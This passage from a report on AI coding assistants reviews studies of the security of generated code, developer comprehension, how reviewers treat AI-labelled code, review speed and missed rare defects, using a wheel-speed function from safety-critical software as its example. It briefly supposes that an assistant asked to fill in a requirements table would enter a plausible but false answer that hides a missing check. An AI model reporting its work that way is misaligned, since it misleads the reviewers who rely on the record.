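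Whether assistants add vulnerabilities seems to depend on the task, the model and the scoring. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code*, attribute much of the disagreement to inconsistent experiments, which differ in evaluation methods, task constraints and levels of expertise. For example, the tasks vary in difficulty. On a problem that most unaided programmers can't solve, an assistant can supply knowledge they lack, which is consistent with the gains on the harder tasks in Asare's and Mousavi's studies. On a short task with a well-known safe solution, an unaided programmer may look up that solution while the assistant offers a common but unsafe one. Perry and colleagues saw this happen with message signing, where Codex often chose libraries whose documentation included warnings that they were insecure.

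The studies also differed in their participants and models. Participants in the two Codex studies were mostly students, and Sandoval's used a less capable version of Codex than Perry's did. Mousavi's professionals used GPT-4o, a much stronger model, though it dates from 2024 and is behind current ones.

Scoring may matter as much as any of these. Perry and colleagues graded each solution as secure, partially secure or insecure, and included programs that did not run in the percentages as a separate category. Mousavi and colleagues excluded programs that did not work, unless they needed only minor changes, and counted a program as insecure if it had any misuse at all. Excluding failed programs makes the comparison less fair to the assistant, because the unaided OAuth programs that remained came mostly from the stronger developers, whereas nearly everyone who had Copilot produced something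 the researchers could score. Counting any misuse as insecure would hide a real improvement or decline if every program had at least one.

These studies do not settle whether a current assistant makes code less secure than its user would have written alone. Their findings on confidence are more consistent, since many people in both the Perry and Mousavi studies believed that insecure code was secure. Only Perry's participants were clearly more confident with the assistant, and Mousavi's professionals were also overconfident about code they wrote unaided. Automation bias may therefore explain some of the overconfidence, but ordinary optimism about one's own work explains a good deal of it. Whatever the cause, a developer's confidence in code they have accepted is poor evidence that the code is sound.

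### From preventing faults to noticing them

Programmers who write their own code have to make its decisions one by one. When writing a function that updates a user's profile, for example, they must decide how it will identify the user, which is a natural time to consider impersonation. If an assistant writes the function, it makes this decision without drawing attention to it, and the programmer has to notice while reading that a decision was made.

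Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then watched 14 of them work with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engineers could choose between adding a profile-update function, starting a new project and fixing a bug, and the instructions did not mention security. None of the 14 put a security requirement in their first prompt, although they had just been interviewed about the subject. Only two caught problems that the task had not pointed out. One saw that the generated function took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could alter anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether any concerns remained and learned from its reply of a kind of attack he hadn't considered.

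The researchers conclude that engineers have shifted from thinking about security while writing code to thinking about it during review, where they face time pressure and do it less consistently. The evidence for this shift comes from engineers' accounts of their work, since nobody in the study coded without an assistant. The observed sessions are better evidence that people who know about a risk do not reliably look for it. Experience made no visible difference, though the most senior participant had only five years.

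Interviews alone give a more reassuring picture. For *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 software professionals with an average of almost 15 years in the industry. The participants generally mistrusted AI suggestions and said they checked them much as they would check a person's code. These more experienced people may really do so. But some of Bappy and colleagues' engineers also described the assistant as a junior colleague whose work needs checking, and did not consistently treat it that way while coding. A manager who asks developers whether they check their assistant's output will probably hear that they do, but that answer is weak evidence of what they do in practice.

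### How well developers understand the code they accept

A developer who accepts an AI assistant's suggestion has read the prompt and may have read the result. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured how well developers understand code produced this way. Their 35 participants, who were students, academic staff and professional developers, each wrote one small Java method unaided and produced another with an AI chat assistant. Both methods had to pass the researchers' tests. The researchers then asked the participants to find planted defects, such as a reversed condition or a number that was off by one. There were four defects in each of these methods and five in a third method that the participants had never seen. The participants did not know in advance that the study would test their understanding.

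| Code searched | Planted defects found | Average time | Share of markings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Produced by the participant with the assistant | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

In this experiment, people who accepted the assistant's code performed somewhere between an author and a stranger to the code, and closer to the author. The difference between self-written and generated code was modest and only just significant when the researchers combined speed and accuracy. Participants who copied most from the assistant, and who pasted the task description into the chat instead of writing their own prompts, did worse.

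The experiment probably overstates how well developers find defects in AI suggestions they have accepted, though. The code was correct when the participants finished with it, and the researchers added the defects afterwards, so a participant could find a defect by remembering how the line used to look. Participants said they had found 59% of the defects in their own code this way, and 34% of those in the generated code. In real work, a faulty suggestion is already wrong when the developer first reads it, so remembering the code doesn't help, and familiarity might even make the faulty line look right.

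The assistant cut average programming time from about 25 minutes to 15, but screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how much checking people did. Ten participants admitted they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described the attitude as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

Understanding one piece of code also matters for reviewing the next. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 engineers who had to use a Python library that was new to them. Half had an assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI help on debugging, reading code and the library's concepts. Those who had used the assistant scored 17% lower (p = 0.010) and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The finding does not serve the commercial interest of Anthropic,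 which sells AI models for programming, employs Tamkin and supported Shen through a fellowship.

The average covers engineers who used the assistant in very different ways. From the recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns. In three of them, the engineers did more of the thinking themselves, for instance by asking for explanations or asking only conceptual questions, and these groups averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz. The other three groups averaged between 24% and 39%. However, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, the engineers chose their own way of working, so these scores don't show that teaching developers the better patterns would help. More able or more curious people may ask better questions. The paper also cites a trial with 211 participants, by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores.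 The gains again went mainly to people who had asked for explanations, and nobody had assigned them to do so.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports another experiment, in which students with ChatGPT scored higher than the others on their programming tasks (89% against 69%) but lower on a quiz about that work two days later (39% against 52%). Reviewers often ask the author about a change after a similar delay.

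Asking an assistant for help reading the code may not make up for the loss. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people answered four questions about pieces of code, and their average scores were nearly identical with AI help (3.22) and without it (3.23). Their reaction times were 11% longer with the help, which indicates a heavier mental load. Scores were high in both conditions, which left little room for improvement, so the help might have raised scores on harder code.

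The best evidence in the assistants' favour concerns the code itself. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application with an assistant and some without, and the assistant cut the median time by about 31%. The researchers then randomly assigned the resulting code to new developers, who extended it without AI help. These developers worked slightly faster on the code written with an assistant, and its quality score was slightly higher, though neither difference was significant overall. The lead author works for CodeScene, which sells the quality metric, but the main outcome, the time the new developers took, does not depend on that metric. The experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common.

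These results are compatible with the losses in comprehension. Ordinary code from an assistant seems no harder for another developer to work with, but the developer who accepted it knows it less well than code they wrote themselves. A reviewer can therefore expect readable code whose author may not be able to explain much of it.

### What to require of the accepting developer

Ticking a box marked "I have checked the AI-generated code" adds little, because developers are often wrong about whether the code they accepted is sound. A team needs the developer to produce something that another person can inspect.

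The developer should start by collecting the written requirements for the code, including what must happen when something goes wrong, and put them in the prompt. The engineers in Bappy's study and most of the developers in Mousavi's left out security concerns, even when they knew the subject or knew that someone would assess it. Specific written guidance may help people remember. In an experiment by Serafini and colleagues that Bappy and colleagues describe, security prompts and guidelines reduced the use of insecure AI suggestions. In the cockpit experiment, by contrast, adding the word "Verify" to each directive changed nothing. The two settings are too different to credit the wording alone for the better result.

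Once the developer has accepted the code, they should record where it meets each requirement, working from the code without asking the assistant. For the wheel-speed function from the first section, the record would look like this:

| Requirement | Code that meets it | Test that would fail without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a reading above 300 km/h | `if (now > SPEED_MAX)` | 300.01 km/h after 300.00 km/h |
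| Reject a change of more than 5 km/h | `return step <= STEP_MAX` | 50 km/h to 56 km/h, and back |
| Reject a reading that has not changed for 20 ms | None | None |

The empty row reveals the fault before a reviewer spends any time on it. Filling in the table takes a few minutes for a function of this size, well under the ten minutes or so that the assistant saved Oertel and colleagues' participants on each task. If a developer asks the assistant to fill it in, the assistant may put a plausible answer in the third row, such as the comparison of the two readings, and the table would no longer reveal the fault.

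It also seems sensible for developers to accept code in small pieces. Seven of Oertel's participants said they had started asking for less code at a time to keep up with it. None of these studies tests whether this helps people find more faults, so a team that adopts the rule should treat it as a precaution. A second person should still write the tests in the right-hand column, because a developer who misreads a requirement will probably repeat the mistake in the test.

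Sometimes the developer cannot complete the record, or can do so only by studying the code as if somebody else had written it. The honest course is then to reject the code or tell the reviewer that nobody has yet understood it. This may be common. *SWE-chat* (2026), which covers real sessions with coding agents, found that agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41% of cases and stopped to ask the user a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. By contrast, *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 observed sessions and a survey of 99 experienced developers, found that professionals keep control of what their agents do. The findings may differ because different kinds of people took part. Either way, a team cannot tell from the name attached to a change whether the named author understood it, but the reviewer can use the record to find out.

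### From security tasks to safety-critical code

None of these studies used code for a car, an aircraft or a medical device. But security tasks resemble safety-critical work in that the worst mistakes are often missing checks for abnormal conditions. A connection that never checks the server's name works normally until an attacker appears, just as the wheel-speed function works normally until a sensor freezes. Programmers who overlook the first omission may well overlook the second.

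In other respects safety-critical projects should do better. Mousavi's task descriptions did not list the protections the researchers looked for, so developers had to know about them already. A safety-critical project has written requirements, and a developer can compare the code with them line by line. It also normally has coding rules and static analysis, which would catch some of the memory and overflow errors that Perry's participants overlooked in C. Professionals at work may also take more care than volunteers in an experiment. One of Bappy's engineers was satisfied with his result in the session but said it would not have satisfied him at work.

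Some difficulties would be greater in embedded software, though, because it has to meet deadlines, share data with interrupts and cope with imperfect hardware, and a developer cannot see most of this by reading one function. Bappy's debugging task comes closest to testing this. Its upload function wrote every user's file to the same temporary location, so files could get mixed up when two people uploaded at once. An interrupt that changes a speed reading halfway through a calculation causes the same kind of fault, which may happen too rarely for ordinary tests to reveal. Assistants have probably also been trained on far less embedded code than web application code, which could make their mistakes more frequent or less familiar.

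The studies therefore give good reason to doubt an unsupported claim that the developer has checked the code, but they do not provide a detection rate for a safety argument. It would be a mistake to copy the 80% from Oertel and colleagues into a tool evaluation report, because it comes from small Java methods that participants had produced earlier in the same session. The planted defects were also all changes to existing lines, so none was a missing requirement like the one in the wheel-speed function.

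## Reviewing a change that an AI system wrote

After the developer accepts the code, a second person reviews it. Many people in the software industry believe that this reviewer checks AI-written code less carefully and tends to approve it. Researchers have tested part of this belief by changing the stated author while keeping the code the same.

### Students and invented authors

In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020), students reviewed 60 small changes to open-source C and C++ programs. People had written all the changes, but the researchers showed each one with a made-up author, either a photograph of a man or a woman or a computer avatar representing an automated repair tool (a program that proposes bug fixes, a technique older than today's language models). The same change could appear to one student as a man's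 work and to another as a machine's. The 36 students who finished lay in a brain scanner and had up to 25 seconds to look at each change and press a button to accept or reject it.

Students accepted 78.0% of the changes with the machine label, 79.7% of those with a man's face and 84.4% of those with a woman's. The differences among the three labels are statistically significant, but most of the spread comes from the higher rate for women. With about 570 decisions per label, chance could easily produce the gap of less than two points between the men's and machine labels. Students also spent the same average time, 21.7 seconds, on changes with either of those labels. The researchers compared brain scans only between the men's and women's labels, so the scans provide no evidence about the machine label.

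The students' opinions were much less balanced than their decisions. When the researchers asked them afterwards to compare the machine's changes with the human ones, they made 23 remarks that the machine's were worse and eight that they were better.

*Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong et al., 2020) used a more realistic task but only ten students. Each reviewed six bug fixes for a Java program that draws charts. They had up to ten minutes per fix and could open the bug report, the tests and the rest of the code. A randomly assigned label attributed each fix to a named programmer or to a repair tool. In fact, a tool had written two of the six.

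| | Machine label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes accepted | 60% | 52% |
| Correct decisions | 65% | 60% |
| Average time per fix | 348 s | 350 s |

None of these differences is significant. The experiment is unusual in scoring whether the reviewers were right, but it has only about 30 decisions per label, so the true difference in accuracy could be 20 points in either direction.

Eye tracking did show that the students spent more time on the changed code when the label named a person, and more time on the tests when it named a machine. The researchers suggest that students may have found the machine's code less readable, or may have wanted to use the tests to check its correctness, since repair tools often produce fixes that pass the available tests without solving the problem. Checking the tests is reasonable when somebody other than the code's author wrote them, but it would mislead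 a reviewer of the wheel-speed function, whose tests have the same omission.

The students rated the human-labelled fixes as more readable, but rated the machine-labelled ones higher for overall quality and said they would rather give a critical task to the machine. In *Mapping the Trust Terrain*, Khati, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on trust in AI tools for software engineering and found that researchers define trust loosely and measure it inconsistently. Asking reviewers whether they trust AI-written code is therefore a poor guide to how they will review it.

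### Professional reviewers and an AI label

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment of this kind. Its 32 practitioners, mostly developers, came from 20 organisations and averaged seven years in the industry. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file, and wrote comments and a decision as on an ordinary pull request. They had no tests to run.

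All the code was human-written. The researchers took it from two popular open-source projects, in versions from before the release of ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. They told participants that their imaginary company let programmers use an internal chatbot called CodeForgeAI as long as they labeled its output. The researchers then labeled pieces of code in two of the four files as the chatbot's. Each label was a highlighted block with the chatbot's name, a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. The labeled pieces ranged from two lines to a 25-line function. The researchers varied the order of the files and rotated the labels, so that every piece appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others.

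Khojah and colleagues used an eye tracker to record reviewers' fixations and saccades. A fixation is a pause of the eye on one spot, here for more than 200 milliseconds, during which the person takes in what is there. A saccade is the quick jump between two fixations. The researchers used total fixation time to measure how long a reviewer spent on a piece of code, and saccade length to measure thoroughness, reasoning that short jumps go with close reading and long ones with skimming.

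Reviewers fixated about 39% longer on the code with the AI label (95% interval 9% to 75%). This main effect is converted from the statistical model's logarithmic scale and is not adjusted for the particular piece of code. The effect was negligible for very short or simple pieces and larger for complex ones. A six-line piece that took about 15 seconds without the label took five seconds more with it, and the 25-line function took 15 seconds more, an increase of 60%. Saccade length hardly changed.

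Many participants said that they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. The researchers conclude that they had spent more time on it without reading it in more detail. That may be right, but it depends heavily on what saccade length means, which isn't settled. Bertram and colleagues, for instance, expected distrustful reviewers to search inefficiently and make short saccades. A reviewer who stops to think about a line would also produce a longer fixation and no change in the saccades, and thinking is a large part of reviewing. The label also highlighted the code and added a prompt to read, while unlabelled code had neither, so some of the extra attention may have gone to the highlighting and the prompt.

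Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files, such as a wrong variable or function call, to make the reviews realistic, but they did not score whether anyone found them, which is the result that matters most for safety. They also told participants that they would not assess performance. The study therefore shows that an AI label changes how long people look at code, but gives no evidence on whether it changes the detection rate. An earlier study that they cite, by Chandrika and colleagues, found that longer fixation on faulty code went with finding more bugs. This gives some reason to hope that the extra seconds are useful, though only for faults that are visible in a line of code.

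### Changed criteria and the use of the prompt

In interviews after the sessions, 20 of the 32 reviewers said that they had judged all the code in the same way. The other 12 had changed their criteria according to what they expected from AI systems. Those with more trust expected few logical errors, so they looked at readability, naming and consistency with the surrounding code. Those with less trust concentrated on whether the logic was correct. One test manager said he paid little attention to AI-written code unless he had time to spare, but his eyes stayed longer on the labelled pieces than on the rest.

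In this experiment, labeling code as AI-written apparently made the more trusting reviewers less likely to look for logical faults. A policy of being "extra careful" with AI-written code would not correct that, because a reviewer could follow it by spending ten extra minutes on naming.

Another participant, a game developer, described a reaction contrary to automation bias. He would assume there was a reason for strangely complex code if a person had written it, but the same code from an AI system would immediately strike him as odd. This is only one person's account, but reviewers do give human authors the benefit of the doubt too. Some participants admitted to reviewing changes from senior or familiar colleagues less thoroughly.

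Fourteen participants used the prompt in the label. Seven treated it as documentation and read it first to learn what the code was for. Five treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to check whether the chatbot had produced what the programmer asked for. The remaining two did both. The researchers had included the prompt mainly to make the label look realistic, but they now recommend giving reviewers access to it on demand.

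An experiment with code that an AI system really had written found similar eye movements. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang (2024) had 28 participants check and repair GitHub Copilot's code in three software projects, and told a random half where it came from. The participants often switched between code and comments, and tended to delete code and rewrite it. According to Khojah and colleagues, those who knew the origin searched harder and switched more. However, people who have to repair code already expect faults, while a reviewer has to decide whether there are any.

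### Polished code and lost intent

Experiments that show reviewers the same code and change only the named author leave out much of what worries practitioners. AI-written code may be unusually tidy, or nobody may be able to explain it, and labeling human-written code as AI-written would not reproduce either problem.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of these worries. The researchers collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit discussions and used a language model to extract the claims about code review from a random sample of 3,100. From these claims they built a theory of how coding agents affect review, with 26 factors and 67 proposed relationships. Because the theory is based entirely on opinions, they present it as a set of claims to test. They also warn that some of the sources may be AI-written and that vendors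 and vocal early adopters are over-represented.

One factor is surface plausibility, meaning that AI-written code looks clean and conventional. Practitioners argue that reviewers take this polish as a sign of quality and read less closely, so they find fewer faults. A sceptical reviewer can compensate by reading every line closely, which takes longer, but polish also tends to make reviewers less sceptical.

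Another factor is opacity, or lost intent, the problem described earlier of code that no author can explain. Practitioners say that having to reconstruct the reasons for the code makes review slower and more tiring, and less effective even when the reviewer gives full effort.

The wheel-speed function shows how lost intent can affect a review. The function takes a parameter called `previous`, and its requirement mentions "the previous one" without defining it. If the controller passes in the last reading received, a single false spike leads to two rejections, one for the spike and one for the return to normal. If it passes in the last reading accepted, the function might never recover from a short fault. Suppose that the last accepted speed was 80 km/h and the wheel slows to 70 km/h while the sensor is faulty. The function then rejects every good reading until the wheel returns to within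 5 km/h of 80 km/h. Without an author who had one of these meanings in mind, the reviewer has to check the calling code to see which one applies and ask whoever wrote the requirement which one is right.

There is little measured evidence on either factor. In *Effects of Coding Norm Violations on Visual Effort*, programmers reviewed Java code after researchers had introduced flaws into its layout, readability and the reputation of its source. They made more and longer fixations on the altered code, and misused capital letters and misplaced declarations attracted the most attention. Untidy code evidently attracts more visual attention, so tidy code with a deeper fault plausibly gets less. But the experiment was about visual effort and trust, and a reviewer distracted by capital letters may also miss the deeper fault.

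Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, compared pull requests by coding agents with those by people in popular Python projects. To measure redundancy, they had a model score how closely each new function resembled the project's existing functions, and took the highest score in each pull request. These scores averaged 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. A second program classified the emotional tone of the reviewers' comments, which contained less anger and disgust when an agent had written the code. The researchers infer that the code looks plausible, which hides the redundancy and may make reviewers less vigilant.

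The study measured redundancy and tone, but the lower vigilance is a guess, and the study's design makes it hard to check. The redundancy scores come from 617 pull requests in a single project, and the comments come from 3,858 pull requests across all the projects, so the study doesn't show that reviewers were pleasant about the redundant changes in particular. People may also be less angry with an agent because there is nobody to be angry with.

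Duplication can be dangerous in safety-critical code. If a brake controller already has a sound check for frozen sensors and an agent writes a second, weaker one for a new feature, an engineer who later corrects the first check may not know that the second exists. A reviewer who sees only the changed lines can't tell that the new check duplicates an existing one.

### Do reviewers wave AI-written code through?

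Some evidence from public projects suggests that people review AI-written code less closely than human-written code. Agarwal and colleagues analysed pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub. People merged AI agents' pull requests several times faster than human ones and discussed them less. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. The equivalent figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Yu and colleagues, whose study they cite, found that reviewers of agents' code approved more and commented less as time went on.

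Other results contradict Yu and colleagues. By early 2026, the share of agents' merged pull requests that had no human review had fallen close to the rate for people's pull requests, about 14%. Reviewers in the experiments either treated machine-labelled code much like other code or spent longer on it. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because more changes could be getting some review while each reviewer gradually becomes less attentive.

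The GitHub figures also depend on how the developer who started the agent is classified. Agarwal and colleagues found that independent review is more common for agents' code than for human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less common if the developer counts as the author. For safety-critical work the cautious choice is the author, as explained under DO-178C, and many of the reviews on GitHub would then not count as independent verification. A fast merge is also ambiguous, because it may follow either a careless review or a quick but adequate review of a trivial change.

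Some teams seem to have gone through periods of merging AI-written changes with little or no review. There is almost no experimental evidence that people review a change less carefully because they know a machine wrote it, and the best experiment found weak evidence of the opposite. Laboratory conditions may hide the effect, though. Khojah's participants reviewed four files in an hour, with an eye tracker on the screen and a researcher in the room. They had no experience with CodeForgeAI, so they had not seen it produce a long run of good changes, and they did not have the workload that practitioners blame for shallow reviews. Dratsch's radiologists, by contrast, saw a run of correct mammogram ratings before the wrong ones.

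The missing experiment would give professional reviewers the written requirements and a set of changes with planted defects, including failures to implement a requirement. Reviewers would first see a run of good changes from both colleagues and an AI system, and then each change would be randomly labelled as coming from one or the other. The researchers would record which defects each reviewer found and how often reviewers objected to correct code, since a reviewer who rejects everything would also catch every defect. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop in detection from 60% to 50%, they would need about 385 judgements under each label, and more if each reviewer contributes several. Khojah and colleagues came close, with random labels, planted faults and reviewers' written comments.

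Even that experiment would test only the effect of the label. Testing the effect of surface plausibility requires putting the same fault in a polished and a rough version of the code. Testing the effect of lost intent requires giving only some reviewers an author they can question. All the experiments so far used ordinary open-source software, mostly without written requirements and never with the formal roles of an inspection, so their results give only a rough indication of how people behave in safety-critical review.

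### The wheel-speed change on a reviewer's screen

Suppose a conscientious reviewer receives the wheel-speed function and its four tests, both labeled as AI-written. The reviewer compares each line with the requirements.

| What the reviewer reads | What the reviewer checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `SPEED_MAX 30000u` | 300 km/h in units of 0.01 km/h | Correct |
| `STEP_MAX 500u` | 5 km/h in the same units | Correct |
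| `uint16_t now` | The type holds values up to 65,535, more than twice the limit | Correct |
| `now > SPEED_MAX` | Rejects 300.01 km/h and accepts 300 km/h | Correct |
| The two subtractions | The smaller number always comes off the larger, so the result can't wrap round to a huge value | Correct |
| `step <= STEP_MAX` | Accepts a change of exactly 5 km/h and rejects anything larger | Correct |
| The four tests | All pass, and each expects the right result | Correct |

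The reviewer might even leave a good comment, for example that no test covers a change of exactly 5 km/h. The author adds the test, and the reviewer approves the change. The record then shows a careful review with a finding and a correction, but the function still accepts readings from a frozen sensor.

This reviewer traced every line to a requirement but never checked whether every requirement had been implemented. The label identifying the change as AI-written would probably not have helped. A reviewer who trusts AI systems would check the naming, which is good, and one who distrusts them would recheck the comparisons, which are correct. The tests pass, so they would not reveal the omission either. A reviewer who spent 60% longer would spend the extra time on the same correct lines, and the eye-tracking data would look like those of a thorough review, because the missing check does not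 appear on the screen.

The prompt could help a reviewer notice that the code omits a requirement, depending on how they read it. In this example the AI system received all three requirements, so a reviewer who checked the code against each one in the prompt would find nothing that implements the third. A reviewer who read the prompt as documentation would probably learn that the function checks whether a speed is plausible, and move on to the code. But if the developer had summarised the requirements and left out the frozen sensor, the code would match the prompt, so the reviewer has to work from the approved requirements.

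## Setting how much code each reviewer checks

Working from the approved requirements takes time. The wheel-speed function has 16 non-blank lines. A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour has almost five minutes for it, enough to look for the code behind each of its three requirements. At 1,000 lines an hour, the reviewer has less than a minute. Coding agents can multiply the code to review without adding reviewers, so whoever runs the review has to limit how much each person checks to keep the claim in the safety argument true.

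### What reviewers find in human-written code

Reviewers missed many defects before AI systems wrote code. The highest detection rates come from inspections. *Advances in Software Inspections* (Fagan, 1986) reports that inspections found 82% of the defects in a 4,439-line program at an American insurance company and 93% in a 6,271-line program at IBM in Britain. The true rates were probably lower, because Fagan could count only the defects that somebody eventually noticed. He had also invented the inspection method he was reporting on.

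Experiments with known defects give lower figures. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers through an outsourcing website to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. The developers found 2.33 of the seven on average, or a third. Nobody found all seven, about a fifth found none, and more experienced developers did not reliably do better.

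Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 developers a code change that failed to check its input properly. This flaw is the security counterpart of the missing check for a frozen sensor. Some developers who had missed it found it after the researchers warned them that the change contained a vulnerability, but 60 of the 146 (41%) still could not find it.

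Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed records from a training programme in which programmers review their own work before testing it. Those who read at 200 lines an hour or slower found more than half of the defects in their code. The table also includes the result for unfamiliar code from Oertel and colleagues' experiment with planted defects.

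| Study | Who reviewed what | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Fagan | Inspection teams, two complete programs | 82% and 93% of the defects eventually noticed |
| Oertel and colleagues | Programmers, short Java methods new to them | 67% of planted defects |
| Braz and colleagues | Developers, one change with one vulnerability | 59%, including those who needed a warning |
| Kemerer and Paulk | Programmers, their own exercises | More than half |
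| Edmundson and colleagues | Hired developers, a small web application | 33% of known vulnerabilities |

These figures cannot be averaged, because the studies counted different kinds of defects in different ways. Fagan's figures come from team inspections, while the other reviewers worked alone. Oertel's participants knew that every method contained defects. But the low figures are more relevant to the wheel-speed function, because both security experiments included defects where the code omitted a necessary check. A team that claims its reviewers reliably catch omitted requirements is claiming better performance than most reviewers in these studies achieved, and the studies did not involve AI.

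### Reading speed and fatigue

The usual advice on reading speed comes from a study by SmartBear, which sells a code review tool. The company logged 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code by 50 programmers at Cisco over ten months. Its founder, Jason Cohen, reported in *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006) that reviewers recorded fewer defects per thousand lines as they read faster and as changes grew larger. In 87% of the reviews done at more than 450 lines an hour, reviewers recorded fewer defects per line than average. SmartBear therefore recommends reviewing 200 to 400 lines at a time, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes.

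SmartBear also promises that reviewers who follow this advice will find 70% to 90% of defects. The Cisco data cannot support that figure because nobody knew how many defects the reviewers had missed. The link between size and defects is also questionable, because a very large change may consist mostly of moved or repetitive code, which has fewer defects per line and which a sensible reviewer reads faster.

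Kemerer and Paulk's result is somewhat stronger evidence for a speed limit, because it held after they allowed for differences in the programmers' ability. But nobody assigned review speeds at random, and the programmers were checking code they had just written. A reviewer who has to understand someone else's code, with no author to ask, may need to read more slowly than 200 lines an hour. Fagan's original inspection rates were lower, at about 125 lines an hour for individual preparation and 150 for the meeting.

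Fatigue limits how long a person can review code carefully. Fagan advised stopping an inspection after two hours because teams found fewer errors after that. Psychologists have measured this kind of decline in simpler tasks since the 1940s. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved in regular steps and report an occasional double step. They missed about one double step in six during the first half hour and about one in four after that. Reading code is less monotonous than watching a pointer, so the decline may not be the same size. But a reviewer who has approved 15 unremarkable changes in a row is in a similar position to Mackworth's watchers.

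Reviewers also report a slower kind of fatigue, which builds up over weeks. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers with heavy review loads at Microsoft and surveyed 2,590 more. Of those who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted programming, 56% agreed that review now drained them more and 24% disagreed. Similarly, 53% agreed that they had less patience and focus for it and 19% disagreed. These are self-reports, and only about 9% of those invited answered the survey, so people who find review exhausting may be overrepresented.

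### Why rare defects are easier to miss

Detection also depends on how often there is something to find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people do an artificial baggage-screening task, looking for a tool among overlapping pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, even though the tools were no harder to see.

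Critics suggested that the searchers had merely become hasty. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that the effect almost disappeared when people could take back a response made too quickly. Wolfe and other colleagues replied the same year with more realistic images of luggage, and found that letting people correct their responses did not remove the effect. They argued that people who rarely see a target demand stronger evidence before reporting one, so they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms.

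The effect also occurs among professionals at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added a set of mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to radiologists' ordinary workload, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the set. When radiologists read the same mammograms in a single session, where half of the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%.

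Suppose, for illustration, that code reviewers looking for faults in changes behave like Wolfe's searchers looking for tools in images. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 changes at each rate.

| Changes with a fault | Share missed | Faulty changes | Faulty changes approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 7% | 5,000 | 350 |
| 1 in 10 | 16% | 1,000 | 160 |
| 1 in 100 | 30% | 100 | 30 |

A tenfold improvement in the code generator reduces approved faults only about fivefold, from 160 to 30, because reviewers become worse at finding the faults that remain. A team that measured a detection rate of 84% when one change in ten was faulty, and assumed the same rate for its new generator, would expect 16 approved faults instead of 30. A better generator could therefore weaken the grounds for a TD1 rating under ISO 26262. Planting defects on purpose, which a later section covers, is one way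 to make faults less rare.

Reviewers are less likely to catch defects when defects are rare, even if they have no opinion about machines. The same would be true if they were reviewing an excellent human programmer's code, so this effect differs from automation bias, although a run of good output could produce both at once.

The remaining faults may also be inherently harder to find. Compilers, static analysis and tests remove many ordinary mistakes before review, and better models make fewer of them. Finding the rest tends to require knowledge of the wider system. Among Newman and colleagues' respondents, 40% said they now met subtly incorrect code more often, and 26% said less often. One interviewee described an AI-written fix for a mail program that solved the reported problem but would have broken how nearly everyone read their mail, which his team noticed only after accepting the fix.

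It is unclear how far any of this applies to code. Wolfe's searchers were looking for a visible object, and a missing requirement is not visible anywhere in the code. A reviewer who checks each requirement in turn isn't really searching for a rare target, since there is something to find for every requirement the code meets. The comparison seems closer for reviewers who read from top to bottom and wait for something to look wrong.

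### What volume has done to review

Several companies and open-source projects now have data on what happens when code arrives faster than people can read it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of lines in an average human-submitted change at Meta grew by 105.9% in a year, while the number of changes per developer grew by 51%. If both averages describe the same changes, lines per developer roughly tripled. Meta attributes more than 80% of the growth in changes to coding agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

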